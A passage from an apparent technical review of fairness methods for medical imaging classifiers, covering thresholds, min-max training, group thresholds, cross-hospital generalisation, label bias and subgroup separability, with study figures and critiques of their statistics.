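Replacing the loss with AUC would not solve the whole problem either, because doctors act on whether a score passes a threshold. Suppose that in both groups A and B, the scores of ill and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, with the ill averaging 1.5 standard deviations higher. Suppose also that all scores in B are half a standard deviation lower than in A. The AUC is 0.86 in both groups, but a threshold midway between the ill and healthy averages of group A flags 77% of ill patients in A and only 60% in B. It also flags 23% of healthy patients in A and 11% in B.

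The shift in scores isn't always a mistake, because correct risks are lower in a group where the disease is rarer.

Error rates at a threshold can change a great deal while the AUC barely changes, as in an example from skin images in *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification* (Shoby, Palmer and Kurian, 2026). A standard network had an overall AUC of 0.897, but at one threshold its true positive rate differed by 10.8 points between younger and older patients and by 12.0 points between the sexes. Changing the training to spread the evidence for disease over more of the network's internal units cut both gaps to below one point, while the AUC rose by only 0.005. The gap in false positive rates between age groups barely changed, from 12.8 to 12.3 points. The figures have no margins of error, and the researchers split the data by image, so the results are weak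 evidence for the training change as a remedy.

Kurian and colleagues argue from such cases that training should penalise the errors that matter at the threshold in use. They say that cross-entropy improves the overall separation of ill from healthy patients, but does not specifically penalise a group whose ill patients score too low or whose healthy patients score too high. Their worst-group penalty does, and it narrowed the gaps in error rates on chest X-rays and retinal maps.

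The argument is sound, but the penalty matches it only loosely because the penalty's formula contains no threshold. It compares scores on the log-odds scale and adds up terms from many patients. Suppose a batch has 48 healthy patients, each given a risk of 12%, and 16 ill patients, each given a risk of 88%. Four of the ill patients are in the worst group. The model ranks every ill patient above every healthy one, and a threshold of 50% makes no errors. The penalty for missed cases is still log 48 + log 4 − 4 = 1.26, and it reaches zero only when the risks are about 7% and 93%. If the image does not justify such confidence, the penalty pushes the model away from calibrated risks. Kurian and colleagues report no calibration results.

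The experiments also use only one rule for choosing the threshold. A screening programme might accept many more false alarms to avoid missing a cancer, and the gaps between groups could be different at that threshold. The experiments do not show that the worst-served group has fewer missed cases, and they do not include a test at an outside hospital.

A simpler alternative is to leave the training unchanged and give each group its own threshold. In the bell-curve example, lowering group B's threshold by half a standard deviation makes both error rates equal. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) provides software that does this with held-out patients. It sorts each group's patients by predicted risk, counts the errors at every possible threshold, and searches for the best combination. A developer can require equal true positive rates, or a minimum true positive rate in every group.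 On heart attack data, a method that enforced fairness on the training patients had no gap in true positive rates on those patients but a gap of 11.8 points on test patients. Group thresholds chosen on validation patients left a test gap of 2.9 points, and accuracy was 87% instead of 89%.

Group thresholds cannot improve the ranking of patients within a group. They also require the patient's group, or a second classifier's guess at it, when the doctor makes the decision. If the predicted risks are calibrated, group thresholds can lead to different decisions for two patients with the same risk. Kurian and colleagues do not compare their penalty with group thresholds, so it is unclear whether changing the training achieves anything that adjusting the thresholds would not.

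## What happens with patients from another hospital or with biased labels?

Min-max training, group thresholds and the scores that developers use to judge them all depend on the assumptions that future patients resemble the patients in the data and that recorded diagnoses are equally accurate for every group. The first assumption may fail at another hospital. The second fails when diagnoses are wrong more often for some groups, and the test set may not reveal this because its diagnoses usually contain the same errors.

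### Fair in Boston, unfair elsewhere

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that built the COVID-19 model, tested whether models that are fair at one hospital stay fair at others in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on the MIMIC-CXR collection from Boston and tested them on unseen Boston patients and on five other collections, one each from Stanford, Alicante in Spain and Hanoi in Vietnam, and two from Bethesda in Maryland. The collections differ a great deal. For example, fluid around the lungs appears in 20% of the Boston images, 39% of the Stanford images and 6% of those from Alicante.

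The team compared six training methods: ERM, balanced sampling, group DRO, two attribute adversaries and a method that averages a network's parameters over training. They trained 3,456 networks, running each method on four diagnostic tasks with four ways of grouping patients, 12 settings and three random seeds. They measured fairness as the gap between two groups in the share of ill patients the network missed.

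The methods worked on Boston patients. For an enlarged heart, this gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was about 20 points under ERM. Group DRO and the attribute adversary could close it while keeping overall AUC similar. But on the "No Finding" task, the networks with the smallest gaps in error rates between age groups tended to have the largest gaps in calibration (correlation −0.85).

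The small gaps did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. For each of 16 combinations of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues correlated the networks' gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere. The correlation ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and age, to −0.50, for a collapsed lung and groups defined by sex and race together. It was negative in five combinations and weakly positive (below 0.5) in three. Overall AUC carried over in every combination, so a developer who checked only overall AUC would miss this problem. The evidence on race comes from one outside hospital, Stanford, because only the Boston and Stanford datasets record race.

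Some patterns do repeat across datasets. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network did better for men than for women in all three collections with the necessary records, and had its lowest F1 score for patients under 40 in each. The F1 score combines the true positive rate with the share of flagged patients who are ill, so it tends to be lower where disease is rarer, as it usually is among the young. The age pattern may therefore be due more to disease rates than to the network.

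### How a change of hospital opens a gap

Yang and colleagues split the gap at a new hospital into two parts:

new gap = old gap + (change in error rate for group 1 − change for group 2)

One of their ERM networks was trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays without disease. On Stanford patients, it wrongly called ill men and ill women healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

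The same reasoning adds a term to the earlier sum for each group's test loss:

loss at a new hospital = training loss + generalisation gap + change due to the hospital

Nothing in the data from the first hospital shows how large the last term will be for each group.

A difference between hospitals can also look like a difference between groups. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers, one for each pairing of nine image networks with 13 findings. Each classifier used a single threshold for all patients. The table gives the differences between racial groups for the Boston and Stanford patients together, then for each hospital alone.

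| Test patients | Median gap in false positive rate | Classifiers with a significant gap in false positive rate | Classifiers with a significant gap in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals | 0.210 | 117 | 40 |
| Boston only | 0.118 | 107 | 0 |
| Stanford only | 0.059 | 54 | 0 |

All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston, and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from Stanford. Much of the apparent racial gap in the combined set was therefore a difference between hospitals. Within each hospital, the remaining gaps appeared at the threshold, as in the earlier example of two groups with shifted scores. The AUC comparison could have missed smaller differences in ranking, because a typical classifier in Boston needed an AUC gap of about 0.08 to reach significance.

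### Does it help if the network knows less about the patient's group?

Yang and colleagues also looked for a measurement in Boston that predicts fairness elsewhere. They froze each network's internal features and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from them. Networks for which this classifier performed better had larger gaps in Boston, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five combinations they highlight.

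They then compared eight rules for choosing a network using only Boston data, across 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute. Choosing the network that revealed least about the patient's group gave smaller gaps at the new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest Boston gap. Among training methods, the attribute adversary had the smallest gaps at the new hospitals on average, ahead of group DRO.

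The p-values for these comparisons, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, overstate the evidence. A rank test on two sets of 42 values cannot give a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴, so the tests probably compared 1,000 random resamples of the results instead of the 42 values themselves. The 42 combinations also reuse the same networks and images, so they are not independent. The comparisons measure only the gap between groups, so they do not show whether the worst-served group did better.

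Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, dispute the idea that a fair network's features should contain no information about the patient's group. If the features have the same distribution in every group, the network flags the same share of patients in each, which is called demographic parity. When a disease affects 20% of group A and 5% of group B, flagging equal shares means the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 15 percentage points, the difference in prevalence.

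A milder rule requires the features to match only among patients with the same diagnosis, which leads to equalised odds. The team compared both rules on CheXpert after removing half of the women with the disease from the data. These are the results for oedema.

| Training | AUC for inferring sex | AUC for oedema | Gap in error rates | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
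| Match all patients | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Match within each diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Both rules narrowed the gap in error rates, and both made calibration less equal. Matching all patients did far more damage on Dutch census data, where the gap in error rates grew from 0.05 to 0.31 and the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. On X-rays, sex remained partly recoverable, and Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies saw benefits because their methods removed only part of the demographic information. They recommend keeping only as much of it as accurate and fair prediction requires.

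This result is compatible with those from Boston, which compared networks that encoded more demographic information with networks that encoded less. It does not replicate them, though, because Parikh and colleagues simulated changes in disease rates within each data set and did not move a network to another hospital. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) notes, as background to its own work on chest X-rays, that fairness gaps need not transfer between sites and that removing demographic information does not guarantee fair behaviour.

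### How often are the labels wrong?

Zhang and colleagues checked the software that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports. A radiologist on their team read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had marked "No Finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnic group, and agreed with the software on only 64.1% of them. In the other 430 or so, the software had labeled the patient healthy when the report did not support that label.

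Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex, ethnic group or combinations of the two, but it did differ by age. It was best for patients aged 18 to 40 and worst for those over 80. The networks in the same study also did worst on the oldest patients, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that wrong labels may be part of the reason.

The age difference could arise even if the software labels reports equally well at every age. Suppose that, at every age, it marks 80% of truly clear reports as "No Finding" and 20% of the rest. If 60% of young patients' reports are clear, 86% of their "No Finding" labels are right. If only 20% of old patients' reports are clear, 50% are right. Whatever the cause, an old patient with that label is more likely to be ill than a young one. The audit also covers only one kind of error, because the radiologist did not read reports that the software had marked as showing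 disease. Nor did the radiologist look at the X-rays, so any mistake in the original report went unnoticed.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that when eight radiologists read the X-rays of 500 CheXpert patients, their disagreements did not fall mainly on any one group. The paper takes this as a sign that label noise is not a major cause of bias. But disagreement reveals only the errors that radiologists do not share. If all eight tended to overlook the same sign in women, they would agree and still be wrong. The result also does not show that the software extracts diagnoses equally well from everyone's reports.

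### How a biased test set flatters a harmful model

In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 test patients, of whom 200 are ill. The records are correct for group A but list 50 of the ill patients in group B as healthy, perhaps because doctors ordered fewer follow-up tests. The training data contain the same error. In group A, every model finds 80% of the ill patients and flags 5% of the healthy ones. The table shows how two models do in group B.

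| Model | Recorded as ill and flagged | Recorded as healthy and flagged | Truly ill and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned the error | 120 of 150 (80%) | 40 of 850 (4.7%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Has not learned it | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 850 (9.4%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

Judged by the recorded labels, the first model treats the groups almost identically, and the second gives group B nearly twice as many false alarms as group A. In fact, the second model is fair, and the first misses 40% of the ill patients in group B. Collecting more test patients from the same source would only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion.

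An outcome from a different source can expose biased labels. Zhang and colleagues linked 42,877 X-rays to hospital records and compared the network's predicted probability of "No Finding" with how long patients stayed. Calibration did not differ significantly between groups when measured against the software's labels, but it did when measured against length of stay. At the same predicted probability, patients in the "Other" ethnic category were less likely to go home early, and results also differed by age. These differences could also come from how hospitals care for these patients, so they suggest possible label bias but do not measure it.

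Machine-made labels can also produce a false alarm. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, scored one network's outlines of neck bones and discs on 76 MRI scans twice, once against experts' outlines and once against those of a second network trained on some of the same expert data. Of 63 tests for differences between groups, none was significant with the experts' outlines, but 11 were with the second network's, all for age. The age gap was smaller with the machine-made outlines (0.6 points of overlap instead of 2.7). But the two networks made similar mistakes, so the scores varied only a quarter as much, and even a trivial gap was statistically significant.

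### Subgroup separability

Whether a network learns an error that affects one group depends on whether it can recognise that group. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, call this ability subgroup separability and measure it as the AUC of a classifier trained to predict the group from the image. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in MIMIC-CXR. On chest X-rays, it was above 0.9 for every attribute they tried, including age and race.

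The theory follows from how a well-trained network handles an image x. It predicts the share of similar training patients whom the records list as ill, averaged over the groups the patient might belong to:

predicted risk for x = Σ over groups a: (recorded risk for x in group a) × (probability that x comes from group a)

Suppose that 80% of patients with a certain finding are ill in both groups, but the records label a quarter of the ill patients in group B as healthy, so the recorded risk there is 60%. If the network can tell the group from the image, it predicts 80% for A and 60% for B, and a threshold of 70% classifies every group B patient with the finding as healthy. If the image reveals nothing about the group, the network gives everyone with the finding the same prediction. When B supplies a tenth of these patients, that prediction is 78%, so the correct labels from group A keep group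 B patients above the threshold. When B supplies six-tenths of them, it is 68%, and the network classifies them all as healthy. The harm is then equal in both groups, so no measure of the gap between them can detect it.

To test this, Jones and colleagues relabelled a quarter of one group's ill patients as healthy in 11 combinations of image dataset and attribute, trained on the corrupted labels and tested on the originals. Where separability was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. Above 0.9, accuracy dropped more as separability rose, mainly for the mislabelled group. The experiment treats the original labels as correct. The MIMIC-CXR audit found that they are often wrong, but Jones and colleagues expect existing errors to matter less than the ones they added.

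The effect of label bias also depends on group size. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise dense breast tissue on mammograms. They grouped patients by which of three makes of scanner was used, and a network can tell these makes apart perfectly. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the second-densest category as not dense. They set the threshold to flag 10% of the validation images labelled non-dense, using either the correct or the corrupted labels. The table gives the mislabelled group's true positive rate, measured against the correct labels.

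| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No mislabelling | Threshold from correct labels | Threshold from corrupted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm scanners | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE scanners | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic scanners | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| A random third | 33.3% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

For the two small groups, the damage was in the network itself, and using correct validation labels barely reduced it. For Hologic, most of the damage came from the threshold. The network still separated dense from non-dense images well, but the corrupted labels made correctly flagged images count as false alarms. This pushed the threshold up until almost half of the dense Hologic images fell below it. When the corrupted labels were in a random third of the images, which no network can recognise as a group, the other two-thirds were harmed just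 as much.

### Why test data from the same source cannot settle the matter

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove a limit on methods that remove information about the patient's group, as an attribute adversary tries to do. They call a data set biased if group-related features of the image help predict the recorded diagnosis even when the features of the disease itself are known. This can happen in three ways: the disease looks different in one group, it is more common there, or doctors label that group differently.

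The proof has three steps. Removing group information has an effect only if ERM would have used it, and an ideal ERM model uses it only if the training data are biased. Removing it preserves accuracy only if it is useless on the test data, which means the test data are unbiased. A random split of one dataset cannot produce biased training data and unbiased test data, so on such a split the method either changes nothing or reduces accuracy.

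As the finding above shows, if the test set repeats the labelling error, a network that predicts 60% for group B scores better than one that predicts the true 80%, so removing the bias lowers the score. This also explains why benchmarks that split one collection at random, such as those of Zhang and colleagues and of Zong and colleagues, find that such methods do no better than ERM. These benchmarks don't test whether the methods would help at a hospital without the bias, so they don't contradict the adversary's good results outside Boston.

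The proof assumes an ideal ERM model that encodes only what it needs for accurate prediction. In the experiments of Parikh and colleagues, every ERM network encoded more about the group than that, so some gain is possible even on data from the same source.

Jones and colleagues then trained 660 networks on the same 11 combinations as in 2023, using the original data and versions with each kind of bias added artificially, and tested them on the original data. The attribute adversary beat ERM only when the researchers degraded one group's images and the group was easy to recognise. It helped little when they corrupted that group's labels or removed some of its patients. Where the groups were hard to tell apart, it made accuracy much worse for both. They acknowledge that it is hard to improve on this experiment with real data, because anyone who had an unbiased dataset to test on could simply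 train on it.

### What min-max training can correct and what it cannot see

The proof does not cover min-max training, which removes no information. Min-max training protects only against changes in the mix of the training groups, so it can correct some of these problems but not others.

| Problem | Can min-max training help? |
|---|---|
| The new hospital has more patients from a badly served group | Yes, if that group is one of the training groups |
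| A disease is more common in one group at the new hospital | Yes, if ill and healthy patients form separate training groups |
| The new hospital's scanners produce different images | Only if the training data include similar hospitals and treat each as a group |
| One group's labels contain more random errors | No, it gives extra weight to the errors |
| The records list many of one group's ill patients as healthy | No, the group's loss looks normal or low |

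Min-max training with three hospitals as groups protects against any mixture of the three, but a fourth hospital with a new scanner may not resemble any such mixture. The Stanford network's extra errors on women in Boston could have come from a difference like this. If so, giving Stanford's women more weight in training might not have prevented the errors.

Random label errors increase a group's weight, as does any outcome that is hard to predict. Systematic underdiagnosis reduces it. In the invented example, 20% of group B is ill but the records show only 15%. A model that predicts only each group's recorded rate has a loss of 0.50 in group A and 0.42 in group B. With a step size of 1, ten updates at those losses would give group A about 2.2 times the weight of group B, so the underdiagnosed group would count for less in training.

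Separate groups for ill and healthy patients help when disease rates change, but they can make this problem worse. The 50 overlooked patients are then in B's "healthy" group. If a model correctly gives each of them a risk of 80% instead of 5%, that group's mean loss rises by about 0.09. If this makes it the worst group, min-max training adds weight to these patients until the model predicts that they are healthy.

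## What helps training gains carry over to new patients?

A remedy helps only if it acts on the cause of the problem. Strong regularisation, for example, stops a network from memorising its training patients but cannot correct a label that is wrong because a doctor missed the diagnosis. The table lists the remedies for each cause.

| Cause of unequal test results | Remedies that act on it | Main limit |
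|---|---|---|
| The network memorises its training patients | Strong regularisation, early stopping, a fairness step on separate patients, refitting only the last layer | Each group needs enough patients to set some aside |
| A group is small | More patients, balanced sampling, size adjustment, larger margins | Only more patients add information |
| The loss does not track diagnosis | Group thresholds, better measurements | Thresholds do not improve ranking |
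| The network relies on a misleading cue | Training groups that combine the cue with the diagnosis | Developers have to suspect the cue |
| Diagnoses are wrong more often in one group | Better labels | Reweighting patients can make it worse |
| Patients come from a new hospital | Training data from several hospitals | The new hospital may resemble none of them |

### Using separate patients for the fairness step

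A network that has memorised its training patients can look fair on them even if it is unfair to new patients. Developers can avoid this problem by measuring fairness on patients the network was not fitted to. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) do this by giving the two players in the training game different data. Developers state their fairness goal as constraints, such as a limit on the share of ill patients the model misses in each group, and each constraint gets a weight. Training then alternates between two steps.

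1. On one half of the data, adjust the model's parameters to lower the average loss plus the weighted amounts by which the model breaks the constraints.
2. On the other half, measure how far the model breaks each constraint, and raise the weights of the constraints it breaks.

The parameters never learn directly from the second half. Only the weights do, and there are about as many of them as constraints. In simplified form, the violation on new people can exceed the violation on the second half by at most

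B × √( (m ln(10/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2n) )

Here m is the number of constraints, n the number of people in the second half, ε the tolerance of the solver, δ the accepted chance that the bound fails, and B the range of values one person can contribute to a constraint. With two constraints, 10,000 people, ε = 0.01, δ = 5% and B = 1, the margin is 0.03. The formula does not include model size, so the margin is the same for logistic regression and a network with millions of parameters.

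Group size still matters because it affects B. A constraint on one group's missed cases averages over only that group's ill patients, so each patient counts for more when such patients are rarer. If they make up 2% of the second half, B is about 50 and the margin grows to about 1.5, which is too large to guarantee anything.

The proofs cover idealised versions of the algorithm, but Cotter and colleagues tested a simpler version on four data sets and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The comparison method used all the training data for both steps. The table gives the results for two small neural networks, chosen because they overfit. The violation is the largest amount by which the classifier breaks any constraint, so a negative value means that it meets them all by some margin.

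| Data | Method | Violation, data for the fairness step | Violation, test data | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Same data for both steps | −0.005 | 0.038 | 35.3% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Separate data | −0.003 | 0.004 | 37.8% |
| Income (census) | Same data for both steps | 0 | 0.011 | 15.6% |
| Income (census) | Separate data | 0 | 0.005 | 16.9% |

Learning the parameters on one part of the data and enforcing the constraints on another made the constraints hold better on new data in three of the four data sets, but not in a task of matching business listings. It also raised the error rate, probably because the parameters were learned from only half the data. The final classifier picks at random among several saved models, which is awkward in a hospital.

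Cherepanova and colleagues' penalties on held-out X-rays failed on CheXpert, but their network adjusted all its parameters to those images, so it could have overfitted them too. In the two-dataset method, only a handful of weights adjust to the held-out data. However, if the network fits every patient in the first half perfectly, the weights have almost no effect, so the method does not replace regularisation. It also enforces constraints rather than minimising the largest group loss. The closest min-max method, from Abernethy and colleagues, measures group losses on a separate comparison set.

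### Refitting only the last layer

Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, limit overfitting by retraining only the last layer of the network for fairness. They train a ResNet-18 with ERM, replace its last layer with a new one, and fit that layer to a small balanced set of images with a min-max loss while the other layers stay frozen. The new layer takes 512 features from the frozen layers, so it has about a thousand parameters, compared with about 11 million in the whole network.

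Refitting only the last layer can work only if the frozen layers have already learned the features that the worst-served group needs. The researchers tested this on a network trained with ERM to recognise blond hair in CelebA. It was right for 94.6% of test photographs but for only 26.8% in the worst of the four groups defined by sex and hair colour. They cut the hair out of training photographs, placed it on a grey background, and refitted the last layer on 428 of these images. Worst-group accuracy on the remaining hair-only images was 86.3%. The network had therefore learned to recognise hair colour well, but its original last layer had relied on other cues.

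The table compares ways of training on the full photographs, averaged over 20 runs.

| Layers trained | Data and loss | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Weighted accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Min-max loss | 100.0% | 39.3% | 91.0% |
| Last only | Unbalanced data, standard loss | 63.3% | 59.8% | 91.3% |
| Last only | Balanced data, standard loss | 87.2% | 73.2% | 90.8% |
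| Last only | Unbalanced data, min-max loss | 87.9% | 71.7% | 88.8% |
| Last only | Balanced data, min-max loss | 86.8% | 80.3% | 89.8% |

Balanced data alone raised the last-layer result by 13.4 points, and the min-max loss added another 7.1. Min-max training of the whole network failed because the network had fitted the training photographs perfectly.

The researchers had no separate photographs of blond men for comparing settings, because the balanced set, with 1,569 photographs from each group, used every blond man in the training and validation sets. The test set has only 180 blond men. If they are the worst group, as is usual in CelebA, the final score has a standard error of about three percentage points.

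The gain was much smaller on a second set of faces, where the task was to tell whether a person was over 35. The smallest group, older women, made up 13% of the training photographs. Refitting the last layer with balanced data and the min-max loss gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.5%, compared with 71.0% for min-max training of the whole network, but weighted accuracy fell from 81.4% to 78.8%. Patient groups defined by sex or age are more like this case than like blond men in CelebA.

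Mao and colleagues also report that refitting any other block of layers except the input layer reduced overfitting. Some of those blocks have millions of parameters, so the last layer's small size cannot be the only reason that refitting it helps. The balanced data probably matter at least as much.

They did not test medical images. Refitting the last layer cannot add features that the frozen layers lack. Cherepanova and colleagues' CheXpert baseline, for example, detected consolidation poorly on validation images and may never have learned to recognise it.

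### Choosing thresholds on validation patients

Group thresholds leave the trained model unchanged and fit just one number per group. Delaney and colleagues compared them with min-max training on census data, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model was XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. The table gives the lowest of four rates: the shares of high earners and of low earners whom the model classifies correctly, calculated separately for men and women. The paper's formula appears to measure the share of positive or negative predictions that are right, but the paper swaps the usual meanings of "false positive" and "false negative", so the formula matches its description of the score.

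| Data | Method | Lowest group score | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | ERM | 70.3% | 90.9% |
| Training | Min-max | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| Validation | ERM | 58.8% | 86.9% |
| Validation | Min-max | 76.2% | 83.9% |
| Validation | Group thresholds | 79.1% | 84.4% |
| Test | ERM | 59.6% | 86.6% |
| Test | Min-max | 77.9% | 84.1% |
| Test | Group thresholds | 80.5% | 84.6% |

The gain from min-max training carried over here. Its lead over ERM was 14.9 points on the training data and 18.3 points on the test data, even though its score for the worst-served group fell from 85.2% in training to 77.9% in testing. The gain carried over partly because the groups combined sex with income, which let the adversary directly raise the weight of the high earners whom ERM missed.

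Adjusting thresholds did slightly better than min-max training on both measures, though the figures have no margins of error. Much of the benefit of min-max training therefore probably came from predicting a high income more often, which changing the threshold does without retraining. A hospital that sees a similar gain should check whether lowering the threshold for the worse-served group would have been enough.

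Thresholds can still overfit if a group has few ill validation patients, because each threshold depends on those patients' scores. Delaney and colleagues had this problem with hate speech and toxic comments, where too few positive examples made the error rates unstable. Giving the method each person's true group instead of an inferred one did not reliably help, so the lack of data was probably the main obstacle.

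Inferring the group worked well on photographs. The method added a second output to the network to predict the person's sex, then merged the two outputs into one. For facial attributes linked to sex, the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 26.4 to 3.9 points, and accuracy fell from 86.7% to 85.8%. Training with an attribute adversary left a gap of 25.0 points.

When the researchers required a true positive rate of at least 90% in every group, using separate thresholds for each group gave 81.8% accuracy on the photographs, compared with 77.6% for an ordinary network with a single lowered threshold. If follow-up appointments are limited, the software can instead maximise the lowest group's true positive rate while capping the share of patients flagged.

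### Larger margins and balanced sampling

A margin is the amount by which the network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for the wrong one. A network can classify all its training patients correctly while leaving some of them very close to the decision boundary, where similar new patients may fall on the wrong side. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, therefore ask for larger margins where data are scarce:

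margin for group a with diagnosis y = C / ñ_y^(1/4) + δ_(y,a)

Here ñ_y is the number of training patients with diagnosis y, reduced when one of the groups among them is very small. C sets the overall size of the margins, and δ is an extra amount for the smaller groups. If the adjusted numbers are 10,000 healthy and 625 ill patients, their fourth roots are 10 and 5, so the first term is twice as large for the ill. During training, the method subtracts the margin from the score for the correct diagnosis before computing the loss. The finished network uses no margins and does not need the patient's group as an input.

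These margins also helped when combined with a method that enforces equalised odds, again on blond hair in CelebA. With the strictest fairness setting and the standard loss, the violation of equalised odds was 6.7% on the training data and 20.3% on the test data. Margins based only on the number of blond and non-blond people gave 2.3% in training and 5.4% in testing, while the full method gave 5.3% in training and 2.8% in testing. Most of the improvement on the test data therefore came from the simpler margins.

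These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers selected the best settings by their test loss and the full method had more settings to search. By the published formula, none of the margins they tried exceeds 0.02, and subtracting 0.02 from a score changes the loss for one photograph by at most 0.02. Unless the software rescales the scores, it is hard to see how such a small change could have such a large effect. With logistic regression on simpler data, the method cut the test violation from 6.7% to 2.8% for US incomes but only from 4.43% to 4.35% for Dutch occupations.

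Deng and colleagues did not compare their method with min-max training on the CelebA or census tasks, and none of these tasks is clinical. Larger margins can also reduce accuracy for new people, as happened for women when Cherepanova and colleagues gave them a larger margin in face recognition.

Balanced sampling is simpler than min-max training because developers do not need to track group losses or tune a step size for the group weights. It should perform as well when groups differ in size but are about equally hard to predict, because near-equal weights are then close to ideal. Min-max training can do better when a small group is easy to predict and another group needs more weight, as on the sentence task of Sagawa and colleagues. It showed no significant advantage on chest X-rays.

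### Choosing the groups

Both methods can fail if developers define the groups by an attribute that shows a performance gap but does not cause it. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* bases its design on a real case, in which a chest X-ray network performed better for one sex than the other and balancing the sexes did not help. The network had used chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and these were not equally common in men and women. When researchers balanced the test images for these devices, the gap disappeared.

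To reproduce this, the team trained 306 models on chest X-rays, faces, handwritten digits and online comments. The X-ray models had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading cue was a pacemaker. The cue matched the diagnosis for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other in training, but for half of each sex in the test set. The table shows average results for group DRO and balanced sampling, apparently over all four collections. For the X-rays, "attribute with the gap" means sex.

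| Groups used in training | Lowest group accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Attribute with the gap | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| Attribute with the gap × diagnosis | 0.699 | 0.074 |
| Misleading cue × diagnosis | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| Both attributes × diagnosis | 0.792 | 0.020 |
| Random groups | 0.693 | 0.075 |

The table gives accuracies and gaps for the groups that showed the disparity, whichever groups the method used in training. Training on those groups did not help them. The small declines in the table could be due to chance, since the standard deviations are about 0.02, but the overall AUC on the test set also fell in 10 of 16 experiments. Training on groups defined by both the cue and the diagnosis raised the lowest accuracy by 0.074 and halved the gap.

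The cue agrees with the diagnosis for 87.5% of the training patients. Reweighting the two sexes can move that share only between 80% and 95%, so the cue remains a useful shortcut. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of cue and diagnosis lowers the share to 50%, so the cue no longer helps predict the diagnosis.

Group DRO and balanced sampling gave similar results throughout. The team calculated that, for most groupings, the best possible weights under either method would bring the training data equally close to the mix of patients in the test data. This suggests that balanced sampling may be enough once the groups are right. However, the team assumed that only the mix of patients changes between training and testing, so the results provide little evidence about groups that differ in how hard they are to classify.

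Giving up to 10% of patients the wrong group label did little harm, as did randomly splitting groups in half. Developers should therefore look for the features that wrongly classified patients share before they choose groups. They can add a suspected cue to the grouping without much risk if enough patients remain in each group. The experiments cover only misleading cues, not wrong diagnostic labels or diseases that look different in one group. Hospitals also often lack records of devices such as pacemakers and drains.

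### Adding patients, measurements and synthetic images

Adding patients from a small group reduces both the network's overfitting and the uncertainty of its test score, whereas reweighting only changes how much the existing patients count. When the outcome is hard to predict from the existing record, a new measurement can help more than additional patients. In the earlier invented group, 60% of patients with an X-ray finding and 40% of those without it were ill, and min-max training left the AUC at 0.60. If doctors add a second finding that is just as informative and is independent of the first among the ill and among the healthy, the risk of illness is 69% with both findings, 50% with one and 31% with neither. The AUC rises to 0.65, and the lowest possible loss falls from 0.673 to 0.654.

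Synthetic images are a newer way to add training data. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on about 68,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection. The generator receives the text of a radiology report and the patient's age, sex and race. The researchers ran each report through it eight times, once for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. Other networks checked whether each image matched the requested age, sex and race, and the researchers discarded the 9.4% of requests that repeatedly failed, nearly all on race. The remaining 565,154 images included 97,903 of Asian patients, for whom there were 2,452 real images.

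Because each report appears with every sex and race, these attributes hardly predict disease in the synthetic set. The researchers pretrained a classifier on the synthetic images and then trained it further on 66,000 real ones. The comparison model started from a network trained on everyday photographs and was then trained only on the real X-rays.

The table gives the overall AUC, the gap in AUC between the best- and worst-served of eight groups defined by sex and age, and the underdiagnosis gap. Underdiagnosis means labeling an ill patient as having no finding, and the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. Each cell gives the result without synthetic pretraining, then with it.

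| Test collection | Overall AUC | AUC gap | Underdiagnosis gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (training hospital) | 0.772 → 0.798 | 0.110 → 0.104 | 0.614 → 0.519 |
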